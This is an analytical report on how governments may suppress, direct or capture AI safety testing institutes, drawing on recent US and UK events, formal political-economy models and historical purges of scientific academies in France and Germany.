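# Government suppression and capture of AI safety research organisations

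## What counts as suppression and capture, and which organisations are exposed

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the American government office that tests advanced AI models had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the office's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the testing office's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the testing office more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the testing office, but pointed to the president's new task force on AI and a report he had commissioned on risks.

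The office, which this report calls the US institute, opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is one of several AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain's is UK AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until it was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

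Whether the White House is managing the US institute or suppressing it depends partly on facts that few outsiders have and partly on how the terms are defined. Suppression means state action that stops an organisation's research or keeps its findings from the public. In state capture, the organisation survives, but office-holders decide its questions, staff or findings to serve their own ends rather than its stated mission. Industry capture is the same distortion in favour of the companies that the body is meant to examine. Direction is a neutral term for control of a body's agenda through its mandate, budget, reporting line or leadership. Every public body is under some direction, and without it the body would not be accountable to elected officials.

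### Safety research and model evaluations

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon to a model acting against the wishes of the people running it. Some of the work is mathematics or the inspection of a model's inner workings, but governments have mostly taken up evaluation.

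To evaluate a model, testers pick an ability or behaviour that worries them, such as breaking into computer networks. They write tasks that a system with that ability could complete, run the model on each task many times and score the results, often comparing them with the scores of earlier models or human experts. The report can go to the developer, to officials or to the public, and it matters a good deal which of them sees it.

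AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one, are harder to score. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists will pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way, so someone has to check every step.

The same article compared this with car safety, where federal staff crash cars, publish the data and prescribe national standards. AI evaluators have less power. Anyone with the money can buy a car to test, but testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A bad result also binds no one, since nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the US institute, as *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in Transformer. Such a body has little besides its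 findings, so an official who controls them controls most of what it has.

### Who pays, who appoints, who opens the door

The state funds a government institute, and a minister appoints its leaders. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reports that the US Commerce Department chose the US institute's leaders in 2024. Companies decide whether to give the institute access to their models. NIST, the standards agency to which the institute belongs, says they work with it "on a voluntary basis". UK AISI has far more money, £66m a year by its own account against about $10m for the US institute, but it also relies on collaboration with developers to see unreleased models. Ministers can still shape the terms of these arrangements. When the US institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said the two sides had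 renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

A publicly funded but autonomous body gets its money from the state, while someone else, usually a university or a governing board, hires and fires its staff. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is close to this model. It draws on more than 80 researchers who stay at their home institutions and use computers from Empire AI, a public-private initiative of the state, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026). A state official who disliked a finding could restrict computing time more easily than he could dismiss a Columbia professor. Grants create a looser version of the same arrangement. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project would support 60 research projects, with total funding of £27m.

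Donors fund a private non-profit, and its board makes appointments. Many of the researchers who study AI risk outside government and the companies that build the models work in such organisations. The Associated Press noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators, but that their companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Private non-profits are therefore the least exposed to government pressure through funding, but companies can easily shut them out.

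A safety team inside a company has the most access to the model, but depends on its employer for pay, jobs and permission to publish. Governments can reach it through the company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December 2026 the White House announced a promise by Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of a voluntary accord to set up in-house teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety. That request adds safety staff, but officials could use the same channel to ask for something else.

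### Seven instruments

The table lists what officials can do to such organisations, roughly from mildest to harshest, and how they can do each in practice. It does not cover what the law permits, which differs between countries.

| Instrument | Government institute | Publicly funded autonomous body | Private non-profit | Company safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name and mandate | By order | Through charter or grant terms | No direct means | Through agreements with the company |
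| Budget cut | Yes | Yes | Public grants only | Only through the company's state contracts |
| Change of leadership | Yes | Where the state holds board seats | No direct means | Pressure on the company |
| Publication control | By order | Grant terms, secrecy law | Secrecy law | Secrecy law, pressure on the company |
| Investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purge | Yes | Pressure on the host university | Pressure on donors and board | Pressure on the company |
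| Dissolution | By order or statute | By statute or an end to all funding | Removal of its legal status | Only by way of the company |

A new name and mandate are often only a policy choice. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed UK AISI to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). That June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the US institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). An institute's tasks matter more than its name, which can be uninformative. The switch to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026 followed a presidential order telling federal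 agencies in general to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so it is not evidence of hostility towards the US institute.

A budget cut works slowly, and officials can defend it as thrift. A change of leadership may replace an organisation's head or the person the head reports to. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the US institute in April 2026, Transformer reported. In October it planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

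Publication control is a rule or order that lets officials withhold, delay or classify findings, though the research may continue. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026 administration officials told the US institute to halt its public model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, and that its staff went on testing models internally. For a body that has little besides its findings, publication control is much harsher than its mid-table position suggests.

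Governments can investigate any of these organisations, including those with no grant to withdraw or post to vacate, so every cell in the investigation row reads "yes". Hiring lawyers and answering document requests costs money even if the investigators find nothing. Investigations also affect people who are not being investigated. In what is called a chilling effect, researchers may start to avoid a topic, or even a word, because they fear punishment, though no one has ordered them to.

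A purge removes staff or members for their loyalties, identity or views rather than their performance. A single dismissal can be hard to classify. Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed Burns's removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, it resembled a purge in some respects. Dissolution is the legal abolition of a body or the removal of all its funds, which has the same effect.

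### Telling suppression from legitimate direction

Taken literally, the definition of suppression covers a parliament that debates a research programme, judges it useless and closes it. Voters elect governments partly to make such choices. Four questions help to distinguish these legitimate choices from suppression. Did officials give their reason in public? Did they follow a lawful procedure? Would they have done the same if the research had produced different findings? Can other people still do the work?

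Suppose that a government institute tests a chatbot from a fictional company, Larch, and finds that it will guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. The minister holds the report back. In one version, she uses an existing statute to publish an order delaying every report on every model, favourable or not, by ninety days so that developers can repair flaws before criminals read about them. University groups can still test the chatbot and publish what they like. This is publication control, but the minister passes on all four counts.

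In another version, the minister telephones the director. Nobody writes anything down, last month's flattering report on Larch stays on the website, and a university group that repeats the test loses its grant. This is suppression, even if the minister sincerely believes that Larch's success is good for the country.

Most real cases will be less clear. Suppose the minister has published her ninety-day order, but the Larch report is the only one still waiting after a year. Her reason, her procedure and the freedom of the universities all look fine on paper, but she has not treated the findings equally, and an outsider can discover this only by knowing which other reports exist. Equal treatment is probably the most informative of the four conditions and the hardest to check. The condition that others be free to publish has a weakness specific to AI. If Larch shows its unreleased models only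 to the government, a university group may have nothing to publish even though it is free to do so.

Failing one criterion does not prove suppression either. A government may have an honest security reason that it cannot explain in public without helping an attacker. It can still explain that reason to a legislative committee in private, and refusing to do so should count against it.

### What it takes to prove capture

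Capture is harder to establish than suppression because the organisation stays open and may look busy. The most careful standard comes from the study of regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that observers diagnose capture almost whenever a firm benefits from a rule. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, where the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

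Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give a falsifiable account of the public interest and show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry. They must also give evidence that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited is not enough, because nearly every firm has a motive, and a firm may gain from a regulator's mistake or from a rule that is good for everybody.

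Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. The distinction applies fairly well to research bodies. A weakly captured institute might skip awkward questions but still find flaws that developers then fix, while a strongly captured one would issue reassurances that made people less safe.

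Carpenter and Moss define capture mainly in terms of industry, though they accept that unions or activists can be captors too. Their definition is harder to apply to office-holders. A minister has some legitimate say over her own department's institute, whereas a mining company has none over a mine inspector, so evidence that she steered the institute does little to prove capture. For state capture, the body's stated mission has to stand in for the public interest, as set out in the statute or published mandate in force when officials took the disputed decision. The accuser must then show that the body's research questions, staff or findings moved away from that mission towards something the office-holders wanted for themselves, such as a quiet election season or a favour to an allied company. Carpenter and Moss's requirement to prove action, intent and effect still applies, with the office-holders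 in the industry's place.

Office-holders can get round this standard by rewriting the mission. If they do so openly and lawfully, it counts as direction, whether or not it is wise, and voters can judge them for it. Carpenter and Moss similarly think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through electorally sanctioned channels than when a regulator starts it.

State capture, industry capture and plain policy are easy to confuse in the 2025 rewriting of the US institute's mandate. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a turn towards industry and national security and away from academia and civil society. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* supports her on the direction of the shift, since it still describes the institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.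 Establishing industry capture would also require proof that companies sought the change and brought it about. Lutnick announced the change publicly, under a president who had repealed his predecessor's AI order within hours of taking office. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who studied American mine safety for Carpenter and Moss's volume, call this sort of thing "electorally sanctioned pro-business government", a phrase Wallach highlights in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*.

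The events of 2026 fit industry capture even less well. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving the US institute's power while security officials sought more say over model evaluation. A company might prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a security agency that could delay its products, but that motive would not show that the company had captured the institute.

Wallach doubts that any case can meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without controversy. Carpenter and Moss come close to conceding this, since they call the proof elusive even for their best American candidate, a defunct airline regulator called the Civil Aeronautics Board. Wallach also warns that talk of capture lets people present an accusation of bad faith as neutral science. Both objections are stronger for capture by a government, because office-holders can classify the documents that would show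 what they intended. Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard may miss real cases, and it will probably miss more when applied to governments. When the evidence shows only the instrument used, it is better to name that instrument. Reporting supports the claim that officials stopped the US institute from publishing, but the claim that the White House captured the institute would need evidence of what those officials wanted.

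## Why governments silence, absorb or spare experts: political theory

Governments sometimes pay experts for research and then want the findings kept quiet. Political economists have studied this conflict for decades, mostly with formal models in which a few actors each choose whatever serves them best. Four of these models are especially useful here. Three describe dictators, and one describes a legislature and its civil servants. None is about AI or research institutes, so any prediction for a research body is an inference. The inference is weaker for elected leaders, who risk their jobs rather than their lives and face courts and parliaments.

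### Able advisers and loyal ones

According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) was the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies, in which a ruler chooses between able experts who may act against him and loyal ones who know less.

In the model, a ruler appoints a vizier, or chief minister. An enemy may then offer the vizier a reward for joining a plot. A competent vizier is better at telling whether the enemy is strong or weak. The ruler wants a vizier with that skill, but the vizier can also use it to judge when betraying the ruler would benefit him.

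As an invented example, suppose a vizier gains 10 from a successful plot, loses 20 from a failed one and gets 0 for staying loyal. Strong and weak enemies are equally common. A plot with a strong enemy succeeds nine times in ten, and a plot with a weak one succeeds once in ten. A vizier who can't tell them apart has even odds of success, so he expects to lose 5 by treason and stays loyal. A vizier who can tell them apart expects to gain 7 by joining a strong enemy and to lose 17 by joining a weak one. He therefore betrays the ruler only when the enemy is strong and the ruler most needs his loyalty.

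Rewards and punishments can't easily fix this, because the ruler may later withhold a promised reward and has to survive to punish the vizier. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, often settle for mediocre but loyal subordinates.

Staff at a research institute can't usually overthrow a government, but they can leak a report, testify to a legislature or resign in public, and the most capable know which finding would do the most damage and when. If the analogy holds, insecure governments should be quicker to purge experts or put loyalists in charge of them, while secure governments should tolerate awkward ones. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, modelled subordinates who choose how loyal to be, and drew attention to what they could do if they left. A model tester whom an AI company would hire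 has less to fear from a minister than a specialist with only one possible employer does.

The problem can be self-reinforcing. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a ruler safer today but makes losing power later worse for him. He then values loyalty more, surrounds himself with less competent people and makes poorer decisions.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* examines when dictators want competent armies. A dictator usually prefers a loyal army, because a competent one often survives a change of regime and so has little reason to save him. He can rely on a competent army only when radical outsiders threaten to destroy the whole elite, including the officers. By the same reasoning, a government might trust competent AI testers more if it thought that a foreign attack or an uncontrolled AI system threatened everyone.

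These theories are fairly imprecise. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists behind the vizier paper called its model a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

### What a frightened expert's report is worth

A ruler who has found loyal advisers still has to decide whether to believe them, because people who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who liked to enter lyre contests. The Greek cities sent him every prize they had, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. Wintrobe argues that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows, because he knows less about what his subjects think.

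In Wintrobe's theory, dictators want some mix of power and personal consumption, according to a review of his book in The Independent Review (1999). They stay in office through repression, which they can adjust quickly, and loyalty, which is fixed in the short run. Repression alone isn't enough because a dictator can't tell how much support he has. Wintrobe found in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (2001) that successful dictators typically keep the loyal support of some groups while repressing others. Such a ruler might fund one academy generously and give another very little.

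Wintrobe's conclusion about fear does not always follow from his premise. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned his argument into a model with a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. Call the prior chance that he is popular p. A popular ruler always hears praise. An unpopular one hears it with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. After hearing praise, both sides put the chance that he is popular at

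p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Repression raises q and so makes praise less informative, but it also makes a crackdown cheaper, since the security forces are already being paid. In a mild regime, the opposition believes the praise and stays at home, so the ruler doesn't need to crack down. In a very repressive one, nobody believes the praise and the ruler cracks down just in case. The danger arises at intermediate levels of repression, and only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place. The ruler then holds off on a crackdown, betting that the praise is real, and the opposition protests, betting that it isn't. Gehlbach and his co-authors compare this with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian dictator, who looked shocked when a crowd jeered him in 1989 and was executed four days later.

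The same formula applies to an institute whose staff fear for their jobs. Let p be the chance that an AI model is safe, say 50%, and let q be the chance that an unsafe model gets a clean report. If q is 10%, a clean report raises the chance that the model is safe to 91%. If frightened testers let 90% of unsafe models through, a clean report raises it only to 53%. The government must then either restrict every model, including the harmless ones, or restrict none and accept the risk.

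A ruler who needs accurate warnings has a selfish reason to protect the people who write them. That reason is weaker if he can check their work elsewhere, for example with university groups or a foreign institute, and it disappears if he doesn't care what they find.

### Buying silence

Wintrobe's ruler worries about what people hide from him, but Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman are more interested in how rulers conceal information from the public. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they argue that many recent autocrats survive mainly by persuading the public that they are competent, and use much less violence than earlier dictators.

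Their model has a ruler, a general public and a small "informed elite". The ruler is either competent or incompetent, and only he and the elite know which. The public judges him by its living standards, by his propaganda and by whatever the elite manages to tell it. If the public concludes that he is incompetent, it overthrows him. He can buy the elite's silence, censor its messages or spend more on propaganda, but each uses money that could have kept living standards up, and the public notices when living standards fall.

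In an earlier draft, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) found two stable outcomes. In one, the ruler co-opts the elite by giving its members money or jobs to keep quiet, and in the other he censors it. Whenever both are possible, he is more likely to survive through co-optation. As long as force isn't too cheap and effective, he uses it against the public only as a last resort, partly because violence is a sign of incompetence.

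Censorship works best when nobody notices it. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, co-opted important shareholders in newspapers, whose supposedly independent boards then censored the papers for him. Guriev and Treisman also cite research showing that Chinese internet users look for ways around an outright block, but not when a site is merely slow or awkward to reach.

Polling supports part of the theory. Guriev and Treisman used Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017 of about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries, and treated graduates as a stand-in for the informed elite. Graduates and other people had similar views of press freedom in countries with a free press, but under censorship other people rated the press as freer than graduates did, and the gap reached almost 8 percentage points. Graduates were also more critical of their leaders than other people were in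 autocracies, and less critical in established democracies. However, a degree is a crude measure of inside knowledge, and people in repressive countries may not give pollsters honest answers.

AI researchers with access to government test results are part of an informed elite. A ruler who follows this logic would first offer them money, posts and prestige. If that failed, he would quietly delay their reports while keeping the institute formally open. He would dissolve it openly only later, since that would show the public that there was something to hide. Guriev and Treisman expect manipulation to fail in highly developed countries, because the educated class is too large to buy off or censor. That protection may be weaker for AI. Even in a country with millions of graduates, only a few dozen people may have tested an unreleased model, and a group that small is easy to buy off or censor.

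In this model, however, the ruler has reason to silence only messages that make him look incompetent. A report that a chatbot helps hackers need not embarrass him unless he has promised that the chatbot is safe or staked his reputation on the industry.

Guriev and Treisman say that democratic leaders also try to manage information, within tighter limits, and that the line between a poor democracy and an informational autocracy is blurred. Their model is therefore the easiest of the three models of dictatorship to apply to elected governments, but it applies only to the extent that voters are uninformed.

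### Why officials learn anything in the first place

The discussion so far has assumed that experts already have their knowledge. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) examines why an official would make the effort to acquire it. In the paper's model, a legislature employs "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who don't. Either kind of official can invest in expertise, but the expertise is specific to the job. The legislature then decides how much discretion, or freedom to make decisions, to give each official. It can't commit to granting discretion in advance, so it grants it only when that suits it at the time.

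Suppose that the effort of mastering a subject counts as a loss of 3 for an official (another made-up number). A zealot who can act on what she learns values the better policy at 5, so she gains 2 by learning. If her superiors will ignore her, she would lose 3 by learning, so she doesn't bother. A slacker never bothers, because he doesn't value discretion over policy. The legislature gives the zealot discretion if her knowledge improves policy by more than her own preferences distort it.

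Expert officials will therefore tend to have strong views about policy. Gailmard and Patty conclude that "neutral competence" is inconsistent with officials' incentives, and that secure jobs and control over policy help to produce expertise. If the testers at an AI safety institute worry a great deal about AI risk, that doesn't show that someone has captured the institute, since people who didn't care would have had little reason to learn the subject. But for the same reason, the testers can't honestly claim to be neutral.

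A research body usually makes no policy, so its closest equivalent to discretion is the freedom to choose questions and publish the answers. If officials take that away, the model implies that the zealots will stop investing and eventually leave, while the slackers will stay. One important difference from Gailmard and Patty's setting is that people who can test AI models for a government can also do it for a company. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether their expertise is valuable in the private sector. They also stress that politicians can't make an enforceable promise not to meddle. Marketable skills make specialising less risky for young researchers but also make it easier for them to leave.

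The damage from losing expertise may not show for years. Clark and Patty (2020), in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, modelled a government that can pursue a policy it likes, but only by losing expertise it might need in a future disaster. If the disaster seems remote, the government may accept that loss and be unprepared when it comes.

### A worked example

These considerations can go on a single scale. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

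A ruler has a research body and three options. He can let it publish, keep its work secret or dissolve it. V is the value of its warnings to him (which may differ from their value to the public), and C is the political cost of letting everyone read them. Secrecy preserves a share k of the research's quality and costs s in leaks, lawsuits and awkward questions. Dissolution costs d in bad press and offended allies. His payoffs are:

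- publishing: V − C
- secrecy: kV − s
- dissolution: −d

If V is 10, C is 6, s is 1 and d is 2, publishing gives the ruler 4 and dissolution gives him −2. Secrecy gives him 10k − 1, so it beats publishing when k is above 0.5. In general, secrecy beats publishing when k is greater than 1 − (C − s)/V. A greater political cost (C) lowers that threshold. When C exceeds s, as it does here, more valuable warnings (a higher V) raise the threshold, because the ruler then loses more if secrecy spoils the research.

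| Case | Publishing | Secrecy | Dissolution | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts stay despite secrecy (k = 0.8) | 4 | 7 | −2 | Secrecy |
| Many experts leave because of secrecy (k = 0.3) | 4 | 2 | −2 | Publishing |
| Harmless findings (C = 1, k = 0.8) | 9 | 7 | −2 | Publishing |
| Warnings worthless to the ruler (V = 0) | −6 | −1 | −2 | Secrecy |
| Worthless warnings and costly secrecy (V = 0, s = 3) | −6 | −3 | −2 | Dissolution |

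In the fourth row, a ruler who has no use for the research still lets the body survive in name, with a website, because keeping it silent is easier than closing it. The ruler prefers dissolution to secrecy only if kV is less than s − d, which in practice means the knowledge is nearly useless to him and secrets are hard to keep. The value of the knowledge may also help explain why Soviet rulers spared physics, which they needed for the atomic bomb, more than genetics.

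A purge lowers both s and k, because loyal staff leak less but also know less. If V is 10, lowering k from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the value of the staff's knowledge to the ruler by 2. That loss is too large if leaks were doing him a total harm of only 1, but it is worth accepting if leaks could bring him down, which is Egorov and Sonin's point about weak rulers.

The ruler can also get k wrong. If he thinks secrecy preserves 80% of the quality but it preserves only 30%, he expects 7, gets 2 and would have done better to publish. As in the dictator's dilemma, he may not discover the mistake, since outsiders can't criticise work they can't read and insiders may be afraid to.

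The error is more tempting because experts don't all resign as soon as publication stops. Suppose k is 0.9 in the first year and 0.3 in every later year. Secrecy then yields 8 in the first year and 2 in each later year, while publishing yields 4 every year. The totals are equal at 12 after three years, and from the fourth year publishing has the higher total. A minister who expects to leave the post in two years will choose secrecy even if he has estimated k perfectly.

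### Conditions to check against the record

Under this model, five conditions should make silencing or absorption more likely, and an observer can look for each of them in advance. The model is far too crude to forecast what a particular government will do.

- The body's findings contradict a flagship policy. This raises C. A critic should be able to name the policy and show that the leader had committed to it before the finding appeared. An unwelcome finding about something the leader has never mentioned should cause much less trouble.
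- The body has a single funder or legal seat. One official can then stop its work with one order, which lowers both s and d. Several independent funders, or a statute that only a legislature can amend, should raise them. Records of how long agencies with different legal foundations survive offer a partial test.
- The ruler can replace the experts. If other people can do the work, he can purge the staff and keep most of k. The sign to look for is how long vacancies last and whether the new staff can carry out the old tests. Experts whom nobody can replace have some bargaining power, as long as the ruler values what they know.
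- The body has weak allies outside the government. Professional societies, legislators, companies and foreign partners can make secrecy and closure expensive by complaining, suing or withdrawing cooperation. Their past behaviour when officials interfered is better evidence than their statements of support.
- The ruler has a way to keep the knowledge while hiding it, such as a classified programme or a security agency that can take over the staff. This keeps k high. It should steer governments towards absorption and away from dissolution.

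Replaceability is the condition most likely to mislead. A ruler who doesn't value experts' knowledge doesn't care whether they can be replaced, so being irreplaceable protects them only when V is high. The conditions also interact, so a body with a single funder can operate undisturbed for decades if it never finds anything that matters to a leader.

Cases could prove the list wrong. If governments silenced bodies with welcome findings as often as those with unwelcome ones, political cost would explain little. If they usually abolished bodies whose secret work they could easily have kept, the argument about k would be doubtful. A proper test must also include bodies that governments have left alone, because the conditions found in famous cases of persecution may be just as common among them.

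### Governments are not single actors

Governments consist of ministries, agencies and advisers who compete for money, staff and the leader's attention, so the weakest assumption in these theories is that a single ruler makes the decisions. A research body can fall silent because one agency wanted its budget and another wanted its experts, without anyone at the top having thought about its findings.

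The worked example can produce this result. Suppose a trade ministry gets little use from AI warnings and answers to companies that dislike them, so V is 2 and C is 6. With k at 0.8 and s at 1, it gets −4 from publishing and 0.6 from secrecy. A security agency finds the same warnings very useful, so V is 10. It routinely keeps secrets, so k is 1 and s is 0, but it thinks publication helps attackers, so C is 3. It gets 7 from publishing and 10 from secrecy. Both agencies prefer secrecy even though all four of their values differ, and neither is protecting the leader. American security officials' reported push in 2026 for more say over model evaluation could fit this account.

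The objection is right about motive, so an institute's silence is weaker evidence of a leader's intentions. It weakens the list of conditions less, because each agency makes its own calculation, and a body with one funder, few allies and replaceable staff is vulnerable to a rival agency as well as to a president. Rivalry can even protect researchers, since two agencies that need the same testers each have a reason to stop the other from closing them down.

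Rivalry between agencies and deliberate silencing should also produce different patterns of interference. In a rivalry, flattering reports should stop along with damaging ones, the interference should coincide with budget decisions and reorganisations, and the winning agency should keep using the research. If a leader is silencing researchers to protect a policy, the interference should follow damaging findings and spare flattering ones. The two can happen together, since an ambitious agency may use an embarrassing report to persuade the leader that it should take over the body that wrote it.

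The motive makes little immediate difference to the public, since a quarrel over office space can lead to suppression as easily as a leader's fear can. State capture is harder to allege in a turf war, because the accuser has to say which office-holders were serving their own ends, and an agency that sincerely believes it can do the work better may not have been doing so.

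## Dissolutions and purges under revolutionary and totalitarian governments

The five conditions should hold, if anywhere, under rulers who faced no free elections and few independent courts, but the history is more complicated than the models. In several of the best-known cases, the government did not object to the research itself, and the scientists' own colleagues did much of the damage.

### The Académie des sciences, 1793–95

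Louis XIV's government founded the Académie des sciences in 1666, and for more than a century its members advised the French crown on machines, maps and manufacturing. On 8 August 1793, less than seven months after the execution of Louis XVI, the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, abolished every academy and literary society that the nation had chartered or endowed.

Grégoire, the deputy who presented the decree for the Committee of Public Instruction, hardly criticised the scientists. In *Projet de décret*, he directed most of his scorn at the literary Académie française, which he called decrepit and an instrument of despotism. He complained that academies in general ranked men who should recognise no superiority except talent, and that patriots were almost always a minority in them. But the Académie des sciences had published 136 volumes and described more than 400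 machines. It was working on saltpetre for gunpowder, the purity of coins and a survey of the meridian that needed another year. It had also given 30,000 livres reserved for a forty-foot telescope towards the cost of the war.

His draft therefore abolished the academies in Article 1 but, in Article 2, let the Académie des sciences continue its government work, with its annual funding, until further notice. In the printed text, the word "décrété" (decreed) follows Article 1 and the last article, which put the academies' gardens and libraries under official supervision, but it does not follow Article 2. The deputies apparently voted for the abolition and left out the exception.

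No scientific finding provoked any of this. The Académie des sciences' *350 Years of Science* attributes the abolition to the Convention's annoyance at the word "royal". That is a little flippant, although Grégoire's speech does suggest that the trouble was privilege and loyalty. Some insiders were on his side. The chemist Antoine Fourcroy had proposed in 1792 that the Académie expel its unpatriotic members, and the painter Jacques-Louis David, an academician in his own field, spoke for abolition on the same day as Grégoire. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the Académie's treasurer, lobbied against abolition through the deputy Joseph Lakanal. According to Merz (1906), the government needed scientists so much that even after the abolition Lakanal got a decree passed allowing the former members to go on meeting to do the Convention's work.

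The government's need for the metric system protected the project better than the scientists working on it. By September a temporary commission was in charge of the system, with Lavoisier, Pierre-Simon Laplace and Joseph-Louis Lagrange among its members. In December the Committee of Public Safety, by then the effective government, removed Lavoisier, Laplace and four others, saying such work should go only to men known for republican virtue and hatred of kings. A revolutionary court sent Lavoisier to the guillotine in May 1794 for having been a tax collector, not for his scientific work.

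Merz dates the end of the suspension to 22 August 1795, when the Convention adopted a constitution that promised a national institute. A law passed that October created the Institut, and the sciences came first among its divisions.

The Convention's dissolution of the academies does surprisingly well on the four tests of legitimate direction. Officials gave their reasons in public and a parliament voted. It abolished flattering and unflattering academies alike, and Grégoire's draft affirmed the right of citizens to form free learned societies. But Grégoire admitted that an observatory or a large chemical laboratory cost more than most individuals could afford, so a free society of astronomers might not have been able to do much research. The Convention wasn't hostile to learning in general. Merz repeats another historian's puzzlement that the same deputies were setting up schools of every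 level that year "with a feverish ardour".

### The Kaiser Wilhelm Society in 1933

The Nazi government did not abolish the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran many of Germany's leading research institutes on a mixture of public and industrial money. On 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which forced officials who were not "Aryan" to retire. Anyone with one grandparent of the Jewish religion counted as non-Aryan, according to MacTutor's *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society*. The law at first exempted some people, including men who had fought at the front in the First World War.

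The physicist Max Planck, then president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, met Hitler but achieved nothing. The Society then dismissed 126 staff, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*. A commission of historians later found that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had removed most of its Jewish employees as early as 1933 "without much resistance", according to the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry's *The Present of the Past*.

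The law and the dismissals that followed affected about 15% of the professors and lecturers in Germany, and many in the profession were willing to assist the purge. Colleagues' reactions ranged from passive acceptance to active encouragement, according to the German research funder DFG's *How research and funding were "Aryanised"*, and many junior staff saw a chance to advance their careers. Berlin's student league considered the dismissals insufficient because official rules still protected some Jewish professors, according to JTA's *More Wholesale Dismissals of World Famous Scholars Ordered by Nazi Minister*, a press report of the time.

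Resistance was rare. The chemist Fritz Haber, who had Jewish parents, ran one of the Society's institutes and had done a great deal for Germany's war effort before 1918. JTA's *Savants Face Discipline by Nazis for Memorial to Prof Haber* describes him as too powerful to fear losing his job. He resigned in protest and died in Basel in 1934. A year later the Society held a memorial for him, a brave gesture that got nobody's job back. The Max Planck Society's *Fritz Haber commemorated* reports that the education minister did not dare to ban the event, so he forbade professors and civil servants to attend, and their wives went in their place.

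The Kaiser Wilhelm Society kept its name, president and institutes, some of which later took part in Nazi crimes. The Max Planck Society succeeded it after the war.

The loyalty-competence trade-off does not explain this purge well. In that model, a ruler gives up expertise to protect himself from treachery, but a biochemist with a Jewish grandmother was no more able to betray Hitler than any other biochemist. The regime wanted the purge for its own sake, and it lost a great deal of knowledge, which economists have since tried to measure, for no obvious gain in security.

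### The takeover of the Soviet Academy, 1928–31

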